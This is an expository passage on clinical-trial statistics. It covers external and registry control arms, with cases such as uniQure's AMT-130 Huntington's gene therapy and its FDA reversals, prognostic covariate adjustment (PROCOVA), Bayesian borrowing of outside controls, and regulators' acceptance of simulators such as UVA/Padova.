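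*Suitability of external controls for drug evaluation in Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (Goemans, Signorovitch and colleagues, 2020) compared the decline of 383 boys from six placebo arms with that of 430 from registries and clinics, after applying each trial's entry criteria to the outside patients. The outcome was the change in six-minute walking distance over 48 weeks. The differences between the groups ranged from 19.4 metres in one direction to 19.5 in the other, none of them statistically significant and with no consistent direction. This is reassuring about the average, but a trial in this disease might hope to detect a benefit of 30 metres, and an error of 19 metres would be enough to hide most of that benefit or to make an ineffective drug appear to provide most of it.

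The boys on placebo in that study did not know whether they were receiving a drug. The 20 boys in ENDEAVOR and their families knew they were, and motor tests depend on effort. This may be one reason the external comparison failed in ENDEAVOR, although registry and placebo patients had shown similar results for walking distance. The two studies also used different scales and different outside patients.

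### How outside patients come to differ

In breast cancer, selection was the main reason outside controls misled. It usually makes the drug look better than it is, because trials exclude the frailest patients and registries do not. Analysts can adjust for recorded factors such as age and tumour stage, but a doctor's impression that a patient will cope well may not be recorded.

Calendar drift means change over time in care, diagnosis or the disease itself. When care improves, older controls have worse outcomes than current controls would. Better diagnosis can create the same bias without changing anyone's health, as Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) showed in *The Will Rogers phenomenon*. Within each stage, lung cancer patients treated in 1977 survived longer than patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. New scans had found small, silent metastases in people whom doctors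 would once have classed as early-stage. When the researchers grouped patients by symptoms instead, survival was similar in the two periods.

In a hypothetical example, three early-stage patients will live 40, 30 and 20 months, and two late-stage patients will live 10 and 8. Average survival is 30 months in the early stage and 9 in the late stage. If a new scan reclassifies the 20-month patient as late-stage, the averages rise to 35 and 12.7 months, although no patient lives longer. Analysts who match patients in a new trial by stage to old controls staged without the scan will credit the whole gain to the drug.

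Differences in measurement can instead bias the comparison against the drug. Doctors detect tumour growth only at the next scan, on average half a scan interval after it happens. If trial patients have scans every two months and registry patients every six, doctors find progression about one month late in the trial and three months late in the registry. The comparison then understates the drug's benefit by about two months. Rating scales add another problem, since a trial trains its raters and a busy clinic may not.

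Missing data bias the result when the patients who leave differ from those who stay. If the sickest drop out of a registry first, the remaining controls look healthier than untreated patients really are, and the drug looks weaker. If people leave because they feel well, the drug looks stronger. Expectation can also make the drug look stronger. Trial patients know they have received a promising treatment, which can improve how they feel, how hard they try in a test and how their doctor scores them. Registry patients don't get this benefit. Errors in time zero, described earlier, add to these biases.

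### AMT-130 and the Enroll-HD registry

The Huntington's disease treatment AMT-130 involved nearly all of these problems. Huntington's is an inherited brain disease that gradually takes away the ability to move, think and live independently, and no approved drug slows it. uniQure's AMT-130 is a gene therapy that surgeons inject deep into the brain in a single operation to reduce production of the protein that causes the disease.

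Its first two studies treated 29 people, 17 of them at the high dose. In the US study, 10 of 26 participants were randomised to a sham operation, and the blinded comparison lasted 12 months. For longer comparisons, uniQure relied on Enroll-HD, an observational study of people with Huntington's. The company selected controls by propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with given baseline characteristics would be in the treated group. Matching on this score balances only the characteristics used to calculate it.

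In December 2024, uniQure (2024) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had agreed that such a comparison "may serve as the primary basis" for an application for accelerated approval, which allows a drug onto the market on early evidence, with confirmation to follow. In the three-year results, released in September 2025, twelve high-dose patients had lost 0.38 points on the cUHDRS, a composite score of movement, cognition and daily function, while 940 matched controls had lost 1.52. uniQure (2025) described this as 75% slowing, with a p-value of 0.003. The company had fixed the analysis plan in advance and submitted it to the FDA.

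According to the company, the agency changed its position five weeks later. In the message, quoted in BioSpace's *FDA Minutes Confirm Challenging Path Ahead for UniQure’s Huntington’s Gene Therapy*, the agency "no longer agrees" that the studies could provide the main evidence. In March 2026 uniQure reported that the FDA had strongly recommended a new randomised trial against sham surgery.

A senior FDA official then attacked the comparison in a call with journalists. The official did not dispute the 75% figure, according to the Reuters reporters Erman and Singh, but said, "What FDA disputes is that those people are a fair comparator." The official also denied that the agency had ever promised to accept the design and said a search had found no written record of such a promise, according to BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial*. Harpreet Singh,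 a former director of an FDA cancer division, gave BioSpace a milder reading, saying that the agency can advise on an external control as a company builds it but can't settle whether it is acceptable until the review is complete.

Pharmaceutical Executive's *uniQure and FDA Clash Over Regulatory Decision for Huntington’s Disease Therapy* (2026) gives the agency's two main reasons. First, Huntington's patients vary and their scores are partly subjective, so a placebo effect is likely in a trial, but people in a registry would not show one because they never thought they had been treated. Second, at 12 months the randomised comparison with sham surgery had shown no benefit, but the external comparison showed one, and the official asked why they disagreed if both were sound.

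Chance is a possible answer, since the sham comparison was tiny. HDBuzz, a news site that scientists write for families with the disease, notes in *The road ahead for uniQure* that this part of the study was designed to test safety. Registry patients lost about half a point a year, so a 75% slowing would reduce the first-year loss by about 0.38 points. If one-year changes vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.75, comparing ten high-dose patients with ten sham patients gives a standard error of 0.34 and about a 20% chance of detecting that effect.

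The official's question is still a good one, because the sham patients offer a rare check on the registry. They joined the same trial, had an operation and did not know what they had received. If they declined more slowly that year than their registry matches, the difference is an estimate of the bias, though a very rough one because it is based on only ten people.

In June 2026, uniQure (2026) announced that the FDA had changed its position again and would accept the three-year analysis as the primary basis of an application, with a confirmatory study to follow. The evidence was still the same three-year comparison of 12 patients, but the agency's leadership had changed. *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* (Bell, 2026) links the reversal to the departures of Marty Makary, who had led the FDA, and Vinay Prasad, who had led its centre for biological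 products. The three positions are therefore better evidence of how much uncertainty different officials would tolerate than of whether the controls were fair.

uniQure applied in September 2026, in Britain as well as the US. According to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*, the FDA accepted the application for priority review in November, with a decision due on 1 May 2027, and tentatively plans a public meeting of outside advisers. The confirmatory trial is to follow about 200 people for three years, two thirds of them on AMT-130 and the rest on standard care. Randomisation will deal with selection and calendar drift. It will not deal with expectation, because people on standard care will know that they have had no operation.

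### Two control groups for the same patients

Four weeks after applying, uniQure published longer follow-up data that were not part of the application. The company compared the high-dose group with 1,337 matched controls from an updated extract of Enroll-HD (uniQure, 2026).

| Analysis of high-dose patients | Treated patients | Their change in cUHDRS | Controls' change | Slowing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
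| 3 years, earlier controls | 12 | −0.38 | −1.52 | 75% | 0.003 |
| 3 years, updated controls | 15 | −0.28 | −1.39 | 80% | 0.005 (nominal) |
| 4 years, updated controls | 12 | −0.90 | −1.61 | 44% | 0.144 |
| 4 years, earlier controls (post hoc) | 12 | −0.90 | about −1.94 | 54% | 0.041 (nominal) |

The last two rows describe the same treated patients. The controls' change in the final row is calculated from the published 54% (53.5% before rounding), assuming that the treated patients' change was the same in both analyses. Replacing one registry extract with another moved the control mean by about a third of a point. That was enough to change the result from non-significant to nominally significant, meaning that the p-value isn't adjusted for the number of analyses the company ran. The company also chose the comparison with the earlier controls after the data were in.

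uniQure's explanation is missing data and survivor bias. By four years, 53% of the data for the updated controls were missing, and the company found that people who left the registry had been declining materially faster than those who stayed. The remaining controls would then be the milder cases, and the comparison would understate the benefit.

The published means give this some support. The updated controls lost 1.39 points in three years, or 0.46 a year, and then only 0.22 in the fourth. Huntington's does not normally slow down. As a rough check, suppose that the 47% who remained lost 1.61 points and that the true average was the 1.94 of the earlier controls. The missing 53% must then have lost d points, where:

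0.47 × 1.61 + 0.53 × d = 1.94, so d ≈ 2.2

A loss of 2.2 points among those who left, compared with 1.6 among those who stayed, is quite believable. The calculation leaves out any correction the company's analysis already made for missing visits. The earlier extract came from the same registry, where follow-up also declines over time, so its four-year figure is not obviously more reliable.

Missing controls cannot explain why the treated patients declined faster in the fourth year, though. Twelve high-dose patients had lost 0.38 points after three years, and twelve, presumably the same ones, had lost 0.90 after four. That is a loss of about half a point in one year, as fast as untreated people had declined in the first three. If the controls had kept losing 0.46 points a year, they would have reached −1.85, and the slowing at four years would be 51%, still well below 75% even after correcting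 for the registry's attrition. With twelve patients, this could be chance. On a separate scale of everyday function, the treated patients hardly changed in the fourth year, and the slowing was 61%, with a nominal p-value of 0.008.

The comparison between doses does not use the registry. After four years, the low-dose patients had lost 1.94 points and the high-dose patients 0.91. Both groups had the same operation and similar reasons for hope, so expectation does not explain the gap well, and this is probably the best evidence for the drug. But only the US study randomised people between doses, and each group had 12 patients. If individual changes vary as much as the p-value of 0.144 implies, the difference of 1.03 has a standard error of about 0.7, so it is not statistically significant either.

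A larger registry would barely have made the comparison more precise. With the earlier controls, the variance is proportional to 1/12 + 1/940, and the 12 treated patients contribute 99% of it. The registry can still bias the estimate, however. The three-year p-value implies a standard error of about 0.38, so the estimate of 1.14 would have lost statistical significance if the controls' true decline had been 0.39 points smaller than measured, about a quarter of their total decline. The two extracts differ by nearly that much at four years.

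### Three refusals

Deramiocel is a cell therapy for the heart disease that kills many people with Duchenne. Its maker, Capricor, applied for approval based on HOPE-2, a small randomised trial that had stopped recruiting early, and an open-label extension in which everyone received the therapy. Capricor compared patients in the extension with outside patients. Untreated patients at Vanderbilt University lost a median of 5 percentage points of ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat) over two years, while treated patients gained 1.9 points, according to NeurologyLive (2025).

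The FDA refused the application in July 2025. Capricor's chief executive told BioSpace that the external comparison was "one of the major issues" in the refusal letter. According to CGTLive (2025), the letter also stated that HOPE-2 had missed its primary endpoint and several secondary ones. The FDA's own slides on the application state that neither HOPE-2 nor the extension had provided evidence of effectiveness. The weakness of the randomised trial thus mattered at least as much as the choice of controls.

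Capricor later reported statistically significant benefits for both arm and heart function in HOPE-3, a randomised phase 3 trial, according to BioSpace's *Capricor Heads Back to FDA With Pivotal Results for DMD Cardiomyopathy Therapy*. The FDA disputed the analysis, and its briefing document tabulates disagreement between two readers of the heart scans and changes to the statistical plan after the study. In July 2026 the agency's advisers voted 9 to 3 that the evidence did not support effectiveness in the heart disease, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2026), a patient organisation. Capricor submitted further data for a narrower use centred on the arms, and the FDA moved its target date for a decision to 22 November 2026, according to RARE Daily's *FDA Extends PDUFA Date for Capricor’s DMD Therapy* (2026). The randomised trial has therefore neither clearly confirmed nor clearly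 contradicted the 6.9-point advantage over the Vanderbilt patients.

Troriluzole is a drug for spinocerebellar ataxia, a group of inherited diseases that impair coordination. Its maker, Biohaven, ran a one-year placebo-controlled trial, which missed its main endpoint in 2022. The company then followed treated patients for three years and compared them with patients from outside the trial. This study met its primary and secondary endpoints, but the FDA refused approval in November 2025. By Biohaven's account, quoted in BioSpace, the FDA objected that the study was poorly designed and open to bias, that unrecorded differences between the groups could explain the result, and that the company had not fixed the analysis in advance. Pre-specification matters more than usual when controls come from outside the trial, because their outcomes may already exist when analysts choose the matching method,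 time points and exclusions.

For AMT-130, deramiocel and troriluzole, a short randomised comparison found no clear benefit, but a longer comparison with outside patients found one. The companies argue that a drug's effect on a slow disease takes years to appear, which is plausible and is why long registries are attractive. But the same pattern would appear if the drugs did nothing and the outside controls were biased, and Sacks and colleagues found it across six treatments. One way to distinguish these explanations is to compare the outside controls with the randomised controls over the period when both exist. Agreement in the first year makes the later results more believable, but if the two groups differ, longer follow-up may only add to the error.

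The third refusal came early in 2026, when the FDA turned down REGENXBIO's gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, a disease in which boys lack an enzyme and a substance called heparan sulfate builds up in their bodies. One of several reasons the FDA gave, in a letter quoted by BioSpace, was that the external controls "lack the comparability" with the trial's patients. Comparability is hard to establish in this disease because some boys lose their mental abilities in early childhood and others keep them, and it may not be clear at the age of treatment which course a boy will take. If the trial has more of the milder cases than the comparison group, the therapy will appear to protect the brain.

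In March 2026 the FDA approved another treatment for the same syndrome, Denali's enzyme therapy Avlayah, on the basis of an open-label trial. Levels of heparan sulfate in the patients' spinal fluid fell by 91%, and the agency judged this reasonably likely to predict a clinical benefit. Each patient's own earlier level serves as the comparison, and levels don't fall that far without treatment. It is still uncertain whether lowering heparan sulfate improves patients' lives.

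### What made accepted comparisons persuasive

Cerliponase alfa treats CLN2 disease, a form of Batten disease, by replacing a missing enzyme through regular infusions into the fluid of the brain. Affected children develop normally until about age three, then lose speech, movement and sight within a few years, and usually die before adulthood. *Study of Intraventricular Cerliponase Alfa for CLN2 Disease* (Schulz, Ajayi and colleagues, 2018) compared 23 treated children with 42 untreated children from an earlier natural-history study. On a six-point scale of movement and language, the untreated children lost 2.12 points every 48 weeks and the treated children lost 0.27.

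With the published standard deviations of 0.98 and 0.35, the standard error of that difference is:

√(0.98²/42 + 0.35²/23) ≈ 0.17

The difference of 1.85 is 11 times as large. To make it non-significant, the untreated children's true decline would have to be 0.6 points instead of 2.12, so bias would have to account for more than 70% of the decline doctors observed. No plausible difference in care, timing or enthusiasm stops most children with CLN2 from deteriorating. For AMT-130 after three years, bias accounting for a quarter of the decline was enough to make the difference non-significant.

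The FDA approved the drug in 2017 without a randomised trial, but accepted only part of the comparison. Its reviewers doubted that the two studies had scored language in the same way, so they relied on the movement scores, and the approval was for slowing the loss of walking ability. They also took account of age, starting score and genetic variant, the main things that might have made the disease milder in one group than in the other.

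The outcome was even simpler for onasemnogene abeparvovec, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. Infants with type 1, the severe early form, never learn to sit without support. Day, Finkel and colleagues (2021) reported that in STR1VE, a single-arm trial, 13 of 22 treated infants could sit alone for at least 30 seconds at 18 months of age, compared with none of 23 untreated infants from a natural-history study. At 14 months, 20 of the treated infants and 6 of the untreated infants were alive without permanent ventilation. Better respiratory care since the earlier study might explain some of the difference in survival, but it would not enable an infant to sit. The FDA had approved the therapy in 2019, based on early results from this trial and a smaller, earlier one.

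A randomised trial also provides a check on the outside patients for this disease. *Nusinersen versus Sham Control in Infantile-Onset Spinal Muscular Atrophy* (Finkel, Mercuri and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of a different drug that raises the same missing protein. In the treated group, 37 of 73 infants gained motor milestones, such as head control, rolling or sitting, compared with none of the 37 infants in the sham group. Untreated infants in a modern trial, with its attention and supportive care, therefore did as badly as expected from the natural-history studies.

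## Can a model help a trial without having to be right?

A trial that keeps some randomised controls can tolerate errors in a model, though how well depends on what the model is used for. If the model only helps account for differences in patients' outcomes, its errors reduce precision but do not bias the estimated treatment effect. If a model or outside data supply part of the control mean, part of their error carries over into that estimate.

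### Adjusting for a prediction

Prognostic covariate adjustment, which Unlearn.AI has trademarked as PROCOVA, uses a model only to explain differences between patients. Before the trial, analysts train the model on past patients who received the control treatment, then freeze it. From each participant's baseline data, the model predicts how that person would fare under the control treatment. This prediction, the prognostic score, is the prognostic digital twin described earlier. Participants in both arms get one, and the final analysis compares their real outcomes while adjusting for the scores:

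adjusted effect = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − β × (M̄₁ − M̄₀)

Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are the average outcomes in the treated and control arms, and M̄₁ and M̄₀ are the average predictions. The slope β, estimated from the trial's own patients, is the change in actual outcome that goes with a one-unit change in the prediction.

In the lung-disease example, suppose the treated patients lose 95 millilitres in a year and the controls lose 205, so the drug appears to save 110. The model had predicted average losses of 245 in the treated arm and 255 in the control arm. Both predictions are far too high for patients on current care, because the model learned from an old registry. But the 10-millilitre gap between them shows that the treated arm happened to get slightly milder patients. If β is 1, the adjustment subtracts that 10 from the apparent benefit, which leaves the true saving of 100.

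The registry's error of 50 millilitres raises both averages equally, so it cancels. If the model also doubled the differences between patients, the gap would be 20, β would be 0.5, and the correction would still be 10. If the predictions were noise, β would be close to zero and the adjustment would change the result very little. Each prediction depends only on facts recorded before randomisation, so only chance can make the two arms' average predictions differ. Over many trials that difference averages zero, even if the model is bad.

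This protection disappears if the score uses anything measured after treatment starts, or if someone chooses the model after seeing the trial's results. An analyst with several candidate scores could then pick the one whose chance imbalance most favoured the drug.

A better model makes the estimate more precise. If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the outcome, they account for a share ρ² of its variance, and adjustment removes that share from the random error:

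variance after adjustment = (1 − ρ²) × variance before

The number of patients needed shrinks by the same factor. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial that would have needed 400 patients needs 400 × (1 − 0.25) = 300. With a correlation of 0.3 it needs 364. A sponsor that mainly wants fewer people on placebo can take the whole saving from the control arm. At a correlation of 0.5, 200 treated patients and 120 controls give the same precision as 200 of each without adjustment:

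0.75 × (1/200 + 1/120) = 1/200 + 1/200

### The proof and a re-analysed Alzheimer's trial

*Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (Schuler, Walsh and colleagues, 2020) proves that in large trials the method keeps the false-positive rate at its nominal level for any prognostic model. It also proves that adding the score to an analysis that already adjusts for baseline variables cannot make a large trial's estimate less precise, if the regression lets each variable's slope differ between the arms. If the drug helps everyone equally and the model correctly predicts the average outcome for each kind of patient, no other standard method using the same baseline data gives a more precise estimate.

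Adding the score improves on ordinary adjustment only when relationships are nonlinear, because a regression on the original variables already captures linear ones. The team, all from Unlearn.AI, showed this in simulated trials of 500 patients, using a model trained on 10,000 past patients. When the relationship was curved, adding the score cut the mean squared error from 0.051 to 0.017. When it was linear, the error was 0.008 with or without the score. When the past patients differed from those in the trial, the score barely helped but did no harm (0.049 with it, 0.050 without).

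Schuler and colleagues then re-analysed a real trial of the fatty acid DHA in 402 people with Alzheimer's disease, using a model trained on 6,919 earlier patients. Adjusting for 37 ordinary baseline variables narrowed the 95% confidence interval for the effect on a cognitive scale from ±2.02 points to ±1.72, and adding the model's score narrowed it to ±1.69. Since the number of patients needed varies with the square of the interval's width, the ordinary variables would reduce that number by about 28%, and the score would reduce the remainder by another 3.5%.

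That comparison slightly understates the score's value, because few trials adjust for 37 variables, and the score combines most of their information into one. But simpler alternatives also do well. In the historical data, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, and the best single variable, part of the baseline cognitive test, reached 0.39. Schuler and colleagues calculated that a trial planned around the model could have enrolled 321 people instead of 402. By the same formula, a trial planned around that one variable would have needed about 340.

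### Qualified in Europe, but rarely used

The European Medicines Agency accepted the method in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (September 2022). The opinion covers randomised phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score or blood pressure. The sponsor must fix the prognostic score using data independent of the trial, and should show that adjusting for it has an advantage over adjusting for a few ordinary variables. The agency declined to qualify any general procedure for building the model, because nobody can know in advance whether a disease is predictable enough.

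Most of the other conditions concern sample size. A model usually performs better on the data used to build it than on new patients, so the sponsor should estimate the correlation on separate data and then multiply it by a safety factor. Unlearn's rule of thumb is a factor close to 1 if the model has been tested extensively on outside datasets, and perhaps 0.5 if it was built and tested on the same dataset. In the 400-patient example, a factor of 0.9 lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.45 and raises the required number of patients from 300 to 319. A factor of 0.5 raises it to 375, which eliminates most of the reduction from 400.

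Suppose a sponsor ignores this advice and enrols 300 people, expecting an 80% chance of detecting the drug's effect, but the score turns out to be worthless. The chance of detecting the effect drops to about 68%. The false-positive rate remains 5%, so much of the harm from the sponsor's mistake falls on the sponsor itself and on the patients who joined a trial that was too small.

EMA reviewers also noted that the false-positive rate can rise when the treated arm is smaller than the control arm. A model trained on untreated patients may predict outcomes less accurately in the treated arm, and standard formulas then underestimate the random error. In the trial with 200 treated patients and 120 controls, they would overestimate it. Robust variance formulas correct for this because they don't assume equal scatter in both arms.

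Regulators have seen little of the method since. At a meeting in May 2026, European regulatory statisticians reported only a few submissions with combined scores of this kind, according to minutes published by EFSPI (2026), a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry. They called the scores problematic because nobody can interpret them, and worried that each company would bring its own. Some doubted that covariates should be used to reduce sample sizes at all, because a trial also needs enough patients to study side effects, secondary outcomes and subgroups.

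The industry statisticians replied that a score used only to improve precision does not obviously need to be interpretable. The mathematics supports this, because the estimate stays unbiased even when the score has no predictive value. They added that sponsors who need smaller trials often narrow the entry criteria or change the outcome instead, which changes the question the trial answers. The regulators' point about side effects is harder to answer, because predicting outcomes under the control treatment does not show what harms a new drug causes.

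### Borrowing outside controls at a discount

With covariate adjustment, the control mean is still estimated from randomised patients alone. A sponsor that can recruit only 50 patients to randomise may want to add real patients from outside the trial, giving each one less weight than a randomised patient. This practice, called borrowing, is usually Bayesian. The analyst summarises earlier information as a probability distribution (the prior) and combines it with the trial's data to get an updated distribution (the posterior).

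The simplest version is the power prior, which multiplies the information from every outside patient by a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Ji (2026) explains in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that, for a yes-or-no outcome, this amounts to counting each outside patient as a fraction of a person. If 60 of 200 outside controls responded, a weight of 0.25 counts them as 15 responders among 50. If 20 of the trial's own 50 controls responded, the combined count is 35 of 100, so the posterior estimate is 35%, halfway between the outside rate of 30% and the trial's 40%.

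The same weight can go into the earlier hypothetical trial, which had 100 treated patients, 50 randomised controls and an outcome with a standard deviation of 1. The 200 outside controls count as 50, so half the effective control information is external:

external share = (0.25 × 200) / (50 + 0.25 × 200) = 0.5

If the external patients did 0.2 standard deviations worse than the trial's controls would, an external share of 0.5 would make the drug look 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 standard deviations better than it is. At full weight, the external share would be 0.8 and the bias 0.16.

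The table gives the consequences, calculated from the normal distribution. It counts only results that significantly favour the drug, so the conventional false-positive rate is 2.5%. The last column assumes half of all tested drugs are useless and the rest have an effect of 0.4.

| Controls | Useless drug looks beneficial | Effect of 0.4 detected | Positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
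| 50 randomised only | 2.5% | 64% | 3.8% |
| Plus 200 fair outside controls, weight 0.25 | 1.5% | 83% | 1.8% |
| Plus 200 biased outside controls, weight 0.25 | 8.2% | 96% | 7.9% |
| Plus 200 biased outside controls, full weight | 27% | 99.7% | 21% |

With unbiased outside controls, borrowing is better on every measure. (The false-positive rate falls below 2.5% because the analysis counts 200 real people as 50, which overstates the random error.) With biased outside controls, a useless drug is three times as likely to look beneficial, even when those controls are given a quarter weight. Yet the estimate is still slightly more accurate on average than one from randomised controls alone, with an expected squared error of 0.026 against 0.030. Whether borrowing was worthwhile therefore depends on whether accuracy or avoiding false positives matters more.

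### The dispute over false positives

Giving the outside data any weight means that some amount of bias will raise the false-positive rate above 2.5%. In the example, half of any bias is added to a useless drug's estimated effect, so a large enough bias will push the estimate past any fixed threshold. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) state in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* that, in general, strict control of the false-positive rate prevents any gain in power from borrowing. They propose openly allowing some extra false positives, with the allowance based on how much the outside data and trial data disagree.

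Kert Viele of Berry Consultants, a firm that designs Bayesian trials, disputes what follows from the result. In *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?*, he argues that the answer depends on what false-positive control is meant to limit, and that borrowing can be the better choice if the aim is fewer false positive conclusions. The second row of the table supports him. Borrowing from fair controls halves the share of positive results that are false, because fewer useless drugs look beneficial and the trial detects more of the drugs that work. His argument relies on the controls being fair, since a bias of 0.2 doubles that share, as the third row shows.

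### Why the data rarely expose a moderate bias

An obvious safeguard is to compare the outside controls with the randomised ones and borrow less if they differ. The oldest form is a test before pooling, in which the analyst merges the two groups at full weight unless they differ significantly. With 50 randomised and 200 outside controls, the standard error of the difference is:

√(1/50 + 1/200) ≈ 0.158

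A true difference of 0.2 is 1.3 standard errors, so a 5% test detects it about 24% of the time. In the other 76% of trials, the analyst pools the groups. A useless drug looks beneficial in about 21% of all trials, only slightly below the 27% without any test.

Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 10,000 randomised controls, because the estimate from the 200 outside patients also has sampling error. Even with an unlimited number of outside patients, it would take almost 200 randomised controls, and a sponsor that could recruit 200 would have little reason to borrow outside data.

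A robust mixture prior adjusts the borrowing gradually. The analyst combines an informative component, built from the outside controls, with a vague one that allows almost any control mean, and gives each a starting weight. Once the trial has data, weight shifts towards the component that better predicted the trial's controls. Suppose both start at 50%, the informative component uses all 200 outside patients at full strength, and the vague one carries about as much information as a single patient.

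If the trial's control mean differs from the outside mean by 0.2, the weight on the outside data rises to about 75%, and the final estimate of the control mean moves 0.12 towards the outside mean. The weight rises because the vague component spreads its probability so thinly that a moderately wrong informative component still predicts the data better. If the difference is 0.5, the weight falls to about 5%, so the method protects against gross errors. A smaller starting weight reduces the damage from moderate errors, but it also reduces the benefit when the outside controls are fair.

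### The FDA's January 2026 draft

On 12 January 2026 the US regulator published draft guidance on these methods, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). It is non-binding. The agency accepts that the usual 2.5% limit may not suit trials that borrow information. With its agreement, a sponsor can define success by the posterior probability that the drug works:

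Pr(d > a) > c

Here d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. A posterior probability of 0.98 means there is a 2% chance that the drug's effect is smaller than a. This interpretation is correct only if the prior accurately summarized existing knowledge, so the case for the result depends on justifying the prior rather than on controlling the error rate.

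Most of the FDA's conditions therefore concern the prior. Sponsors should explain why a trial without borrowing is not feasible, search for all relevant earlier data by rules set in advance, and include evidence that counts against the drug. They should normally have patient-level outside data. They should also express the prior's influence as an equivalent number of patients, and simulate the trial under various degrees of conflict between prior and data, including the case where the drug has no effect. In the worked example, these simulations would reveal the 8.2% in the third row before anyone enrolled. Simulation can't show whether a bias of 0.2 is plausible, because that depends on the patients and their care.

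According to the draft, methods that borrow less when the data disagree often have better error properties, but they require more choices, such as how to measure disagreement and how quickly to cut the borrowing. An analyst could tune those choices to favour the drug, which is a good reason to fix them before the trial.

The agency cites only one completed approval that involved borrowing from an earlier trial, the 2022 approval of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection. Its phase 3 analysis borrowed from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of the same product. This is safer than borrowing controls alone, because a randomised comparison includes its own control group, so differences in care between the two trials largely cancel. The draft's examples of adding outside controls to randomised ones are all proposals. They include two cancer trials, GBM AGILE and Precision Promise, that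 reuse controls who joined the same trial earlier. These patients at least share the trial's procedures, though care may have changed since they joined.

FDA statistician James Travis said on the agency's *Guidance Recap Podcast* that borrowed information intended to support approval should ideally match the quality of phase 3 trial data. Few registries would meet that standard.

European regulators are more reserved. According to the EFSPI minutes, they are neither for nor against Bayesian methods, but false positives remain an important concern in confirmatory trials. They want sponsors to explain why a trial needs outside data before discussing how to weight that data.

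### Correcting a model with real outcomes

Prediction-powered inference is a family of methods that uses a small number of real outcomes to correct a large number of predictions. Suppose that a model can predict the control outcome for N people with baseline data, but only n people have actually had the control treatment and a recorded outcome. The estimate of the control mean is:

average prediction for the N people + average of (actual − predicted) for the n people

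In the lung example, if the model predicts 50 millilitres too much loss for everyone, the first average is 50 millilitres too high. In the real controls, the average error is 50 millilitres in the other direction, so the sum is right.

In a randomised trial, the treated participants can serve as the N people. Their estimated control mean is M̄₁ + (Ȳ₀ − M̄₀), and subtracting it from their actual average gives:

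effect = Ȳ₁ − [M̄₁ + (Ȳ₀ − M̄₀)] = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − (M̄₁ − M̄₀)

This is covariate adjustment with β fixed at 1, which is risky because a noisy model would add its noise to the estimate. Refined versions estimate β from the data, as PROCOVA does.

The number of real outcomes still limits the precision. Even with unlimited predictions and the best slope, the variance of the control mean is (1 − ρ²)/n times the outcome variance, where n is the number of real controls and ρ is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, 50 real controls give the same precision as 50/0.75, or about 67, would without predictions. An analyst who simply adds 450 generated patients to the 50 real ones assumes the precision of 500 real controls. That would require a correlation of about 0.95, which few models achieve when predicting an individual's course.

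The correction also assumes that the real controls used to estimate it resemble the N people whose outcomes the model predicts. Randomisation guarantees this within a trial, apart from chance differences, but not if the N people come from a registry or from a generator that invents their baseline data. For example, if the model errs only for severe patients and the real controls are milder than the N people, the correction will be too small.

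### When no randomised controls remain

Without randomised controls there is no correction term, so the estimate becomes Ȳ₁ − M̄₁, the treated patients' actual average minus their predicted average. The 50-millilitre error that cancelled in the adjusted trial now shifts the estimate by the full 50 millilitres.

Covariate adjustment requires a model that ranks patients well, and an error in the overall level of its predictions does no harm. A single-arm trial requires the overall level to be correct. A model that predicted the same correct average for every patient would therefore work well as a control arm, even though it would be useless for adjustment. If a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with outcomes and a constant error of 50 millilitres, it would be excellent for adjustment, but using it as a control arm would make the estimated treatment effect wrong by 50 millilitres.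 Success as a covariate, or a high correlation with past outcomes, is therefore little evidence that a digital twin can replace controls.

A model trained on registry patients doesn't account for the effects of trial visits, trained raters and patients' raised hopes. If the model predicts outcomes for both arms, the resulting error cancels out when the arms are compared, as long as it is equal in both. In a single-arm trial, the error is counted as part of the drug's effect.

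If a trial has randomised controls, an analyst who distrusts the model can ignore it and compare the arms directly, which is impossible in a single-arm trial. Yang and colleagues advise analysts who rely on outside data to decide explicitly whether the result is primary, supportive or exploratory evidence, or is unsuitable for any causal conclusion.

A handful of randomised controls would restore a check on the model, though a coarse one. With 20 controls and an outcome with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of their average is 0.22. The comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a model error of about 0.6 standard deviations. That is good enough if the drug's expected effect is several times larger than 0.6, but not if it is 0.4.

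## When have regulators accepted simulation in place of human or animal data?

Regulators have accepted simulations as evidence since at least 2008, mostly in place of animal tests or new trials of drugs already known to work. The best-known models are based on equations from physics or pharmacology and are used to assess safety, image quality or dose. None of the cases below involved a generated control arm for a new drug.

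### Insulin algorithms and virtual diabetics

In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova, known as UVA/Padova, as a substitute for animal tests of artificial pancreas algorithms. An artificial pancreas is for people with type 1 diabetes, who do not make enough insulin to control their blood glucose. It links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through an algorithm that decides how much insulin to deliver. An overdose can cause seizures or death, so developers used to try new algorithms on animals before people. According to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, nobody has used animal experiments to design such algorithms since the FDA accepted the simulator.

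The simulator follows glucose and insulin through the body with equations that balance what enters the blood against what leaves it:

change in blood glucose = release from liver + absorption from food − use by tissues − loss in urine

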